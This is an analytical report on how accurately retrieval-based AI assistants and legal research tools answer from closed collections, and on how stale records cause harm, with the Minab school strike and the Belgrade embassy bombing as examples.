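Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Median scores were higher, from 0.86 to 0.96, because most answers scored well and a minority scored very badly. The models almost never abstained, and the highest rate was 1.4%. Their answers were also far too long, averaging 5 to 17 more claims than the expected answer. In one of the bad answers cited by the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B stated that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. In others, Qwen3-32B offered a pregnant woman a grant that isn't available in Scotland, and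 gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the deadline.

The scores are probably too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku achieved a median of 0.92, which requires the expected answer to support at least 86% of the claims in the model's answer. Yet this model's answers contained almost 17 more claims than the expected ones, so the small model that checked them may have marked many unsupported claims as supported. However, the team compared the checking model's judgments with people's on a sample of 100 outputs and found only minor differences.

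The formula is also poor at detecting omissions. In the example above, recall is perfect because there are nine supported claims and only eight facts, but several of those claims could repeat the same fact while the answer leaves out the exception that decides the case. For these reasons, and because an average F1 score isn't a share of correct answers, the results can't be compared directly with GOV.UK Chat's 90%.

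*Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of retrieval more directly, using 7,929 multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from 687 UK government documents on public health. Without retrieval, the best model had scored 92.5%, and people with brief use of a search engine had scored 88%. When eleven models could search the documents, ten scored between 95.6% and 99.5%. One of the ten had only 4 billion parameters, small enough for an agency to run on its own machines. The eleventh, which was smaller still, scored only 66%.

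Adding a keyword search to the embedding search improved the results for every embedding model. With one small embedding model, the right passage ranked first 74% of the time, up from 63%. Most of the models that wrote the answers did best when given three to five passages. Beyond that, extra text mainly added noise.

Multiple choice is easier because a model can rule out wrong options without fully knowing the answer. So Feldman and colleagues also had the models answer 760 questions in their own words, with up to 15 passages to read. Apart from the smallest, the models generally included the key points, with completeness rates of about 88% to 97%. But even the best model stayed within the relevant passage in only 64% of its answers. The rest of its answers added guidance from elsewhere, which may have been correct but wasn't needed.

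An agency therefore can't prevent omissions just by retrieving more text, since the model may then give users many rules that don't apply to them. The high completeness rates also don't rule out errors like those LITRG found, because the study judged each answer against a single passage, so an exception on another page didn't count as missing.

### Questions outside the collection

Every question in the public health study came from the guidance, so the study couldn't test what happens when the collection has no answer. GOV.UK Chat's 88% answer rate likewise covers only questions within the assistant's scope. The limited evidence on questions the official pages don't answer comes from smaller cases.

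The Canadian tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, is limited to official pages. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada asked it six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, and it answered two correctly. Publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. When a member of parliament asked why a specialised government tool did worse than public ones, Auditor General Karen Hogan said Charlie struggled with business questions because it contained only general information on personal income tax. *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*, on openparliament.ca, records the exchange.

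The result drew headlines such as that of Nardi (2025), *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, which called the tool "wrong most of the time". Six questions are too few to support that claim, and chance could explain the gap between two and five. Hogan's explanation is still plausible, and the agency has since expanded what the collection covers. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *100-day Service Improvement Plan*, a newer version that uses generative AI began covering specialised business topics, such as tax credits and rules for particular industries, in November 2025.

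Alaska's state courts built an assistant called AVA for probate, the process of passing on a dead person's property. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes how staff turned the courts' guidance into question-and-answer pairs. The chatbot was supposed to use only this material, but when the team asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, which does not exist. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that every model the team tried produced false information like this.

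Testing AVA took a lot of work. Twenty queries cost about 11 cents under one set-up, but people had to check every answer. The team found its list of 91 test questions too long to keep using and cut it to 16, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. The project was planned for three months but took well over a year. The courts released AVA in January 2026, after giving up their original aim of matching the help that their human staff provide.

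## Do legal research tools built on closed databases beat web search?

Alaska's court assistant worked from a small set of questions and answers. Government lawyers need far more material, because any statute, regulation or judgment might decide a case. They can search a specialist publisher's closed database or ask a general chatbot to search the web, where much of the law is free to read.

### Why law is a good test

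Legal publishers' closed collections are among the best kept. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the American market. Their databases hold statutes, regulations and court decisions along with editors' notes, so it is hard to blame a weak result on a neglected archive like the Icelandic one.

The publishers also track whether each case is still valid. American courts generally follow earlier decisions until a court with the power to do so overrules them. An overruled judgment stays in the database unchanged, so its text does not show that it was overruled. Status services check later decisions and mark the cases they overrule. Westlaw's service, KeyCite, marks them with a red flag. An embedding search does not detect this status from the judgment's text, so it can confuse overruled rules with current ones, just as it can confuse old and new benefit rates.

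Finally, a lawyer can check the answers. Each claim should rest on an authority, such as a statute or judgment, and anyone with access to that source can see whether it supports the claim.

### What the 2024 tools got wrong

When legal publishers added AI to their databases, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval had cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't choose them to suit a conclusion. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

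Westlaw's tool hallucinated in about 33% of its answers, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each did so in about 17%. Lexis+ AI did best overall, with 65% of its answers both correct and properly sourced, compared with about 42% for Westlaw's tool and 19% for Ask Practical Law AI. These figures are now out of date, and the researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing even during the study. The questions were also deliberately hard, so an agency can't use the rates to judge how often everyday queries went wrong.

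The study doesn't show how the legal tools compare with web search either. GPT-4, the general-purpose model it tested, hallucinated more often than the legal tools, but it answered without searching any sources. The result suggests only that searching a legal database works better than not searching at all.

The results are more useful for comparing closed collections with each other. Ask Practical Law AI searched only about 90,000 documents of guidance written by the publisher's lawyers. Of its answers, 62% were incomplete, mostly because the collection was narrow. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had access, in principle, to all the documents they needed. Their errors came from failing to find the right documents or misreading them.

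Magesh and colleagues identified likely causes of the hallucinations by comparing each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the tool retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated idea with a similar name. In Westlaw's tool, 61% of hallucinations involved faulty reasoning, often about documents that looked relevant. Several answers stated the opposite of what a court had decided.

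Finding the right document can take legal reasoning. One test question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases because it matched the wording of the question. The question was about negligence, and a system that doesn't identify the legal issue before it searches will look in the wrong place, however good its collection is.

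### How an overruled case becomes current law

According to one answer from Lexis+ AI, when a driver in California can't produce identification, police may make a limited search of the places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. The answer described a case called *Arturo D.* as upholding such a search without a warrant, and cited *People v. Lopez*. Both cases are real, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.*, so the rule was no longer current.

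A court that overrules a case normally describes the old rule before rejecting it. A search about drivers without identification will find *Lopez*, but the best-matching passage may well be the description of the old rule. If the system passes that passage to the model without the part that rejects the rule, the model is likely to report the rule as valid. Alternatively, the model may have received both parts and misread them. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents the tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so they couldn't tell which step failed.

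Checking the status of the cited case wouldn't have caught this error, because *Lopez* is good law and the warning belongs on *Arturo D.* Similarly, in response to a question on abortion, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, but cited a different case that described *Casey* and hadn't been overruled. A useful check would have to look up every case whose rule appears in the answer, even if the answer doesn't cite it.

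Using status information clumsily may even do harm. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing any source. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations but left out those to red-flagged cases. If so, it kept the false claim and removed the citation that would have exposed it.

### Three legal tools against ChatGPT

*VLAIR* (October 2025), a study by the AI testing company Vals AI, directly compared three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT using web search. Each was given 200 questions from large American law firms, though Vals AI later dropped one question because of a wording error. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had written them.

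The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They did better on authority, meaning the relevance and validity of their sources, with an average lead of six points. Authority made up 40% of the overall score, so that lead added only 2.4 points, and all four products scored between 74% and 78% overall. Lawyers working without AI scored 69%, partly because their shorter answers left out elements that the scoring guide required.

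ChatGPT had the better sources only on questions that required the most recent guidance or information. Vals AI attributes this to ChatGPT searching the live web by default, while legal products often restrict themselves to their own databases. ChatGPT was also the only participant whose score didn't fall on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14. On the one question that asked for a survey of all 50 states, it gave a complete and correct answer but supported it with only a handful of public sources.

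The tools also differed in what they did when a search failed. In eight cases ChatGPT reported that it couldn't find the right document, and it often went on to answer from its training instead. Such answers could earn partial credit in the study. In a government office, an answer like that might be right, but nobody could check it without doing the research again.

Lexis and Westlaw did not take part in the Vals AI evaluation, although Vals AI invited the most widely used legal research vendors. Participants could withdraw before publication, so the results cover only companies that chose to remain. Vals AI also had a customer relationship with at least one of them. Magesh and colleagues mention that legal databases return noticeably different results, so three smaller products can't represent the two large ones. The questions also specified which body of law to search, which made sources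 easier to find.

Even so, the study suggests that accurate answers don't require a closed legal database. The database's advantage was in its citations, which matter more to a tribunal than to a casual user because the losing party is entitled to check the reasoning.

### Finding every relevant law

Some government work requires finding every relevant provision. In 1982 the US Department of Justice set out to count federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could offer only a rough guess of 3,000. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation is poorly suited to this kind of task because it retrieves only the few passages that match best.

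*What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, describes the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a system designed for such surveys. Its collection is a legal code, such as the US Code, which is public and runs to about 33 million words. STARA differs from other tools in how it processes the text.

First, software divides the legal code into its smallest numbered parts and records each part's place in the hierarchy of titles, chapters, sections and paragraphs. It then joins very short parts and splits very long ones, aiming for about 1,000 words each. In the team's experiments, pieces under 100 words often lacked context and pieces over 2,000 words were too complex for the model.

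Next, STARA adds the context a reader would need to understand each piece. One paragraph of the code consists only of a phrase about "efficiencies or cost savings" from moving agencies and staff to "the Corporation", which means little on its own. STARA attaches the section headings, the definition of the Corporation (the US International Development Finance Corporation) and the opening words of the sentence, which appear higher up the page and require the president to send Congress a reorganization plan. These additions show that the phrase is part of a duty to report to Congress. In the team's example, an ordinary retrieval system supplied only the neighbouring paragraphs.

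The user then describes what counts as relevant, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter cuts the code down to several thousand candidates, though the user can switch it off at greater cost. A language model then reads the candidates one by one, marks each as relevant or not, and gives its reasons.

Without the added context of definitions and cross-references, STARA still found 99% of the known federal crimes, but only 58% of what it returned was correct, compared with 98% for the full system. So STARA is thorough because it reads every candidate, and the added context mainly helps it reject provisions that merely look like crimes.

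San Francisco's city attorney used STARA to list the city's commissions, which nobody had managed to count reliably. It found all 111 known commissions that fitted the city's definition and 33 more, in 20 minutes and for $0.86 of computing. Two city employees searched one part of the city's laws for about two hours. One found 60% of the known commissions there, and the other found 86%.

### What the recall figures measure

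Surani and colleagues compared STARA with two web research products, OpenAI's Deep Research and Google's Deep Research, and with Westlaw's tool for surveying laws across jurisdictions. Each had to list every federal statute that defines a crime.

| System | Provisions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 1,983 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Google Deep Research | 282 | 89% | 14.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 84 | 88% | 4.4% |
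| Westlaw survey tool | 113 | 42% | 7.2% |

Recall here means the share of a 1,469-entry list that a tool found, not the share of all federal crimes. The list comes from a 2019 project by two research organisations, the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center. Google's 14.4% corresponds to about 212 listed provisions, and some of its other finds were valid but not on the list. The project compiled the list by searching for typical phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". STARA also uses a keyword filter, so the list and STARA could both miss the same unusually worded crimes, and STARA's recall across all federal crimes could be lower than 99.8%.

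The rival systems had some help and one serious handicap. The team gave each system three attempts and reported the best. But it barred the web products from opening the 2019 list or a similar one, and discarded runs in which OpenAI's product did so anyway. The test needed this rule to prevent systems from copying the answers. In real use, though, web search is good at finding ready-made lists. A web tool allowed to use that list could have matched most of STARA's result, though not the 514 further crimes that STARA found. The Deep Research products were also newly released at the time, and web agents have improved a great deal since.

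The difference between STARA and Westlaw is harder to dismiss. Both work from closed collections, and the US Code is public, so Westlaw did not lack documents. Its tool still found only about one in fourteen of the listed crimes and cited 121 provisions that don't exist. Surani and colleagues write that STARA found 17 times as many provisions as the best rival system, but that is its ratio to Westlaw. STARA found about seven times as many as Google's product.

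### Unemployment law in fifty states

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test using LaborBench, a set of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the American states. A typical question is whether a state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. The correct answers came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months compiling each year.

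| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |

Of the two commercial tools, Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found, while Westlaw AI answered yes far too often. Asked which states can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI wrongly named 20 states, in some cases because it had misread laws on deducting child support. When the team asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, it changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 66% to 83%.

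Afane and colleagues report that both commercial tools had lower F1 scores than a program that answers yes to every question. They give that program's score as 67% in their table and 73% in their text, but neither fits their other results. For every 100 questions whose true answer is yes, Westlaw AI got 91 right and missed 9. Its precision was 50%, so it also gave 91 wrong yeses, for a total of 100 errors. Since it was wrong on 42% of all questions, about 42% of the true answers must be yes. The figures for STARA and Lexis+ AI imply nearly the same share. Always answering yes would then give an F1 of about 59%, which is well above Lexis+ AI's score but slightly below Westlaw AI's. Westlaw AI's accuracy only equalled that of a program that always answers no, which would be right 58% of the time.

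The paper also gives two accuracy figures, 66% and 70%, for the best ordinary retrieval system from an earlier study. By either figure, that system was more accurate than both commercial products, though its lead over Lexis+ AI could be as small as two percentage points.

There are two reasons not to treat the table as a neutral ranking: the Stanford group behind STARA ran the test, and Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question. The limit forced the team to cut most of the explanation that the other systems received and to leave out some complex questions. An agency that bought the product would face the same limit, so the result is useful evidence about the product as sold, but weaker evidence about how well Westlaw's database could support a better tool.

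STARA's accuracy also takes time. STARA needed about 50 minutes to survey all fifty states on one question, with four tasks running at once, and days to complete the full benchmark. Both commercial companies advertise that their tools can produce such surveys in minutes.

### When the experts' table is wrong

STARA seemed to have made 181 false claims that a state had a particular law. When Afane and colleagues read the statutes, they found that 135 of the claims were correct and the government's tables were wrong. Counting those 135 claims as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

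Many of the omissions concerned when a state may let people keep benefits that it overpaid. For California, the tables listed financial hardship as the only ground. The statute also lets people keep the money if they were not at fault and recovering it would be unfair, or if their employer pressured them into the overpayment. An assistant that used the official tables as its closed collection would have missed both grounds, and a claimant might have repaid money unnecessarily. For Michigan, the tables had nine omissions across 31 questions. Even careful lawyers could miss such provisions, because states describe the same idea in different words and sometimes place the relevant rule in a definition or a cross-reference.

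The 92% needs some caution because the team corrected only STARA's score. Checking Westlaw AI's 596 apparent false positives would have taken too long. In a sample of three question types, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false positives turned out to be right, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. A full correction would probably help Westlaw AI, which usually answered yes, and could hurt Lexis+ AI, which often answered no. Some corrections also involved judgment. For example, the team counted Minnesota as having a self-employment program because it considered one of the state's training schemes equivalent. Nobody checked the cases where STARA and the government's tables both showed no relevant law in a state.

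STARA's own misses show two weaknesses. Its keyword filter excluded some provisions with unusual wording, even though they were in its database. The database also contained only statutes, so STARA missed the rule on looking for part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, where it is in regulations or official policy.

### Agents that use both

Most of these tests predate AI agents that can spend an hour on a question and move between the web and a legal database. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Vals AI, tested 13 models that could search the web, search court decisions and read documents in full. The decisions came from CourtListener, a free database run by a non-profit. Practising lawyers wrote the 413 questions, each with a checklist of about nine points that a correct answer must cover.

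An answer passed only if it met every point and its cited sources supported it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions. It earned 85% of the available points, so most of its failed answers were missing something important. Neither figure is comparable with the 80% accuracy in the 2025 study, which gave partial credit and used different questions. The models came out between February and June 2026, and there are already newer ones.

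Without tools, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on only 8.7% of questions, while the weakest model with tools passed on 12.6%. Models learn a lot of law in training, but they still need to look it up. More searching did not help by itself. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed on 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 29 calls. The stronger models spent more of their effort reading and checking what they found.

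Drozdov and colleagues didn't test the web and the case-law database separately, so their results don't show which helped more. The models averaged about 27 web searches and 11 case-law searches per question, but Claude Opus 4.8 used the two about equally. On a sample question about a Virginia haulage firm with two faulty refrigerated trailers, the models fell short in different ways. Grok 4.3 searched only the web and earned 76% of the points. Kimi K2.6 covered every point but cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid sources but missed one point.

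The models passed 28.7% of questions about whether a rule was still good law, slightly above their overall rate of 27.2%. That is encouraging because CourtListener has no service that shows whether a case is still good law, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). The models had to work this out by finding and reading later decisions. They passed only 20.4% of questions that required them to reconcile conflicting authorities or combine several sets of rules.

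### When the right authority is missing

Even the best-kept collection will sometimes lack the case a lawyer needs. The system should then abstain, but it may offer the nearest match instead. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured how often models do this. Each of the 5,314 test items showed a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's ruling removed. The model had to choose the missing ruling from five candidates or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right ruling with a similar one from another case.

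The six ordinary language models in the test still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of the items where none was right. Most were small, cheap models running with little reasoning, so the largest models may do better. Demir also tested "decision models", which write no text and return a probability for each option. The most cautious one made the same mistake in 30% of the items with no right ruling, but it also abstained in 26% of the items where the right ruling was an option.

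When Demir accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to people for unnecessary review rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for a court filing, since a needless check takes a few minutes and a wrong citation can mislead a judge.

Courts already see what happens when people skip that check. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. Closed databases don't prevent this. That month, a federal court dealt with filings whose writer admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

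### Checking citations against an incomplete database

Software can do some of the checking, but its results depend on the collection it checks against. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked AI agents to find them. GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, tested in a different set-up, caught 63% of the errors, and 76% of its warnings were correct.

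Some false alarms arose because the free database, CourtListener, was incomplete. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as fake and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of those it did not flag by searching further, including on the web. The agents were worst at spotting wrong page references, partly because the official page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and Lexis. These page numbers and their status services give the paid closed databases a clear advantage over free sources.

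*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how much an incomplete database can distort a result. Ovcharov checked the statutes cited in 400 AI answers about Ukrainian law against a database of citations drawn from the country's court decisions. When the database held about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the models' citations appeared to be invented. When a later version held 331 million, the figure for the same answers was about 1% or less. All 54 citations that the smaller database had flagged were real.

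An agency that uses its own collection to check an assistant's citations could easily make the same mistake. If the checker can't find a source, the citation may be false or the collection may have a gap. It is therefore sensible to search a second database or ask a person before rejecting the citation.

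## What happens when a closed collection goes out of date?

When a search finds nothing, a careful system has reason to abstain. Iceland's archive, frozen in 2013, usually led to an abstention when its articles lacked the needed information. An outdated record gives no such signal, because the search finds it, the model reports it correctly, and the citation leads to a real official source. In February 2026, an outdated record seems to have led the United States to fire missiles at a school in Iran.

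### How fast records go wrong

Suppose that a share r of the facts in a collection changes each year, that every record is equally likely to change, and that nobody rechecks any of them. After one year, a share of 1 − r is still right. The same proportion of those survives the second year, and so on, so the share still right after t years is:

(1 − r)^t

If 5% of the records that are still correct become wrong each year (an illustrative rate), roughly 30% of all records are wrong after seven years, since 0.95^7 is about 0.70. The table shows the share that is wrong at three rates of change.

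| Years without a check | 1% change a year | 5% change a year | 10% change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 7 | 7% | 30% | 52% |
| 13 | 12% | 49% | 75% |

In real collections, some facts change faster than others. If half the records change at 1% a year and half at 9%, the average is still 5%. But after seven years, about 7% of the slower-changing records are wrong, compared with 48% of the faster-changing ones. A single review date for the whole collection would waste effort on the slower records and come too late for the faster ones.

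An agency can estimate its own rate, r, by rechecking a random sample of records. If 30 out of 200 four-year-old records are wrong, 85% are still correct, and r is 1 − 0.85^(1/4), or about 4% a year. With a sample of that size, the 15% error rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, which is good enough for planning reviews.

### Why retrieval hides a record's age

An outdated record matches a query about as well as a current one, as with the old and new Carer's Allowance limits. Ranking newer pages higher, as GOV.UK Chat does, helps only if the collection holds a newer page on the same subject.

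A search can return outdated entries that nobody has fixed while leaving out those that have been corrected. Suppose a database lists 100 buildings as military, but five have since become civilian. If an analyst corrects three of those five entries, a search for military sites will no longer return them. It will still return the other two, which look just like the 95 correct entries.

A groundedness check doesn't catch the fault either, because the answer agrees with the retrieved record. A person who follows the citation finds the same statement in an official database. Someone who would hesitate to trust a ten-year-old web page may well assume that a government keeps its own records up to date.

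### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during morning lessons. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Much of what follows comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, although public satellite images support part of it.

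The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied data labelling the school building as a military target. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. The label had once been right, because the building was originally part of the naval base, but a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

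Public images showed the change. The New York Times compared them and found that the watchtowers had gone, the building had three new public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and its walls were now blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found a play area on Google Earth from as early as 2017. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, open mapping data also showed the building's new use, and the school had been online for years.

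Accounts differ on how old the military's information was. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, reports that the imagery was seven years old. 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua about CNN's reporting, says the intelligence on the school was ten years old. Both could be right if the label was older than the latest picture. But a seven-year-old picture would date from about 2019, when the fence, entrances and play area already existed. If so, the military may have been able to find the error without newer imagery, by having someone compare the picture with the label.

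An analyst did notice the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But according to The Decoder, that tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

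The databases also contained warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform that officers used to develop targets. Staff updated some records, starting with mobile targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most direct threat to US forces. That order made military sense, but it left many fixed sites unchecked.

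A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). That rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. The mission also found that the United States had acted with "recklessness" (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The White House and State Department rejected the mission's report.

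### The death toll and the unpublished investigation

There is no final casualty count. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. The UN mission counted at least 178 deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for the other strike. Just Security and Michigan Public (2026) both report at least 165. The New York Times reports at least 175, citing Iranian officials, and Cohen reports 182 (168 children and 14 adults), citing Iranian state media.

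The military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. According to Cohen, members of Congress said the investigating officer had submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command had withheld it. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote. Its full report could change some of the details above.

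### Separating stale data from reliance on AI

The military was also using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Anthropic's Claude model worked alongside Maven, but accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Neither account shows that Claude picked the school.

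In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. In September, however, reports on the unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on AI among the causes. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI, but the article's summary also cites outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

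凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of US reporting, reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. In the same account, a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If both statements are accurate, those staff were relying on a safeguard that Palantir never claimed to provide.

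The March and September accounts are therefore compatible. The label had been wrong for years before the war, and a hurried officer without AI could have copied it into a strike plan. Correcting the label would probably have prevented the strike whatever software the military used. Without the software, the label would still have been wrong, although slower work might have given someone time to check it.

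AI also increases the number of decisions that depend on old records. O'Connor reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If 1% of the first 1,000 had wrong labels, ten wrong targets would have been struck in a day. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He warned that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing military tasks. Just Security suggests that Maven may also have given the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence", but this depends on whether the system accepted the agency's labels unchecked.

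### The embassy in Belgrade

The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, during the Kosovo war, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

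George Tenet, then the CIA's director, described three failures to a congressional committee that July. The method used to locate the arms agency was badly flawed. None of the databases for checking targets held the embassy's correct location, although it had moved there in 1996. Nobody who reviewed the target caught either mistake. Tenet called database maintenance "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" but said it had suffered because the agency's workforce was spread thin.

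Outdated data caused harm at a different stage in each case. In Minab, an outdated record made a school a target. In Belgrade, a faulty attempt to locate an address produced the wrong target, and the error went unnoticed because the databases used to check it were outdated. A correct entry for the embassy probably would have helped, but updating the list of arms agency sites might not have. An agency therefore needs to maintain the records it uses for checking as carefully as those it uses for answers. If a planner checks a target against an outdated list of protected sites and finds no conflict, the result is falsely reassuring.

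### What the open web would have added

The open web had nearly everything needed to question the Minab label, including dated satellite images and signs of a working school. But the government also had access to these facts, and one of its analysts had written them down. Just Security argues that the information was available but the military lacked a reliable process for raising it before a strike. Web access would have given staff another chance to notice the problem, if someone had time to use it.

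The wording of the search would also have mattered, because a check that starts from the record's own description tends to confirm that description. A query about naval facilities in Minab would probably have returned pages about the base, which did exist, next door to the school. To find the school, the system would have had to search for what stood at the exact coordinates.

The web would have added much less in 1999, when people could not look up a foreign building on free online satellite maps. A search might have found the embassy's address, since embassies want visitors to find them, but the planners thought the building was an arms agency and had no reason to search for an embassy. A diplomat who had visited the building could have told them what it was.

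### Dates and forced review

The simplest remedy is to put three dates on every record: when someone collected the evidence, when someone last compared the record with that evidence, and when someone last edited the entry. With only one date, correcting a spelling mistake can make a ten-year-old fact look new. The software also has to keep the dates attached when it splits documents into passages, and pass them to the model and the reader. Even then, the dates can't show whether an old record is wrong. In Minab, commanders had reportedly already received warnings that the data was old.

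Expiry goes further, because the system stops relying on a record after a set period unless someone confirms it. Suppose staff recheck every record once every T years, correct any errors and spread the work evenly. At any moment, the time since a record's last check ranges from zero to T years, so the average share still right is:

(1 − (1 − r)^T) / (−T × ln(1 − r))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If 5% of records change each year, a seven-year review cycle leaves an average of 16% of records wrong, a two-year cycle about 5% and a one-year cycle about 2.5%. More frequent review reduces the errors but never removes them all.

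Keeping records current also takes a lot of labour. Reviewing 100,000 records every two years, at half an hour each, would take 25,000 hours a year, or about 15 full-time staff. Checking a military target properly would take much longer, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said that he could already barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. Agencies therefore have to set priorities, ideally by combining how likely a record is to be out of date with how much harm an error would cause. By that rule, a building on the edge of a naval base in a populated area should be among the first things checked, even though buildings change slowly.

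Expiry also replaces stale answers with coverage gaps. If a benefits page expires while it is still correct, claimants lose a good answer, so showing a warning may be better than removing the page. For a fixed military target, blocking use of the expired record makes more sense, because delaying a strike usually does less harm than hitting a school by mistake.

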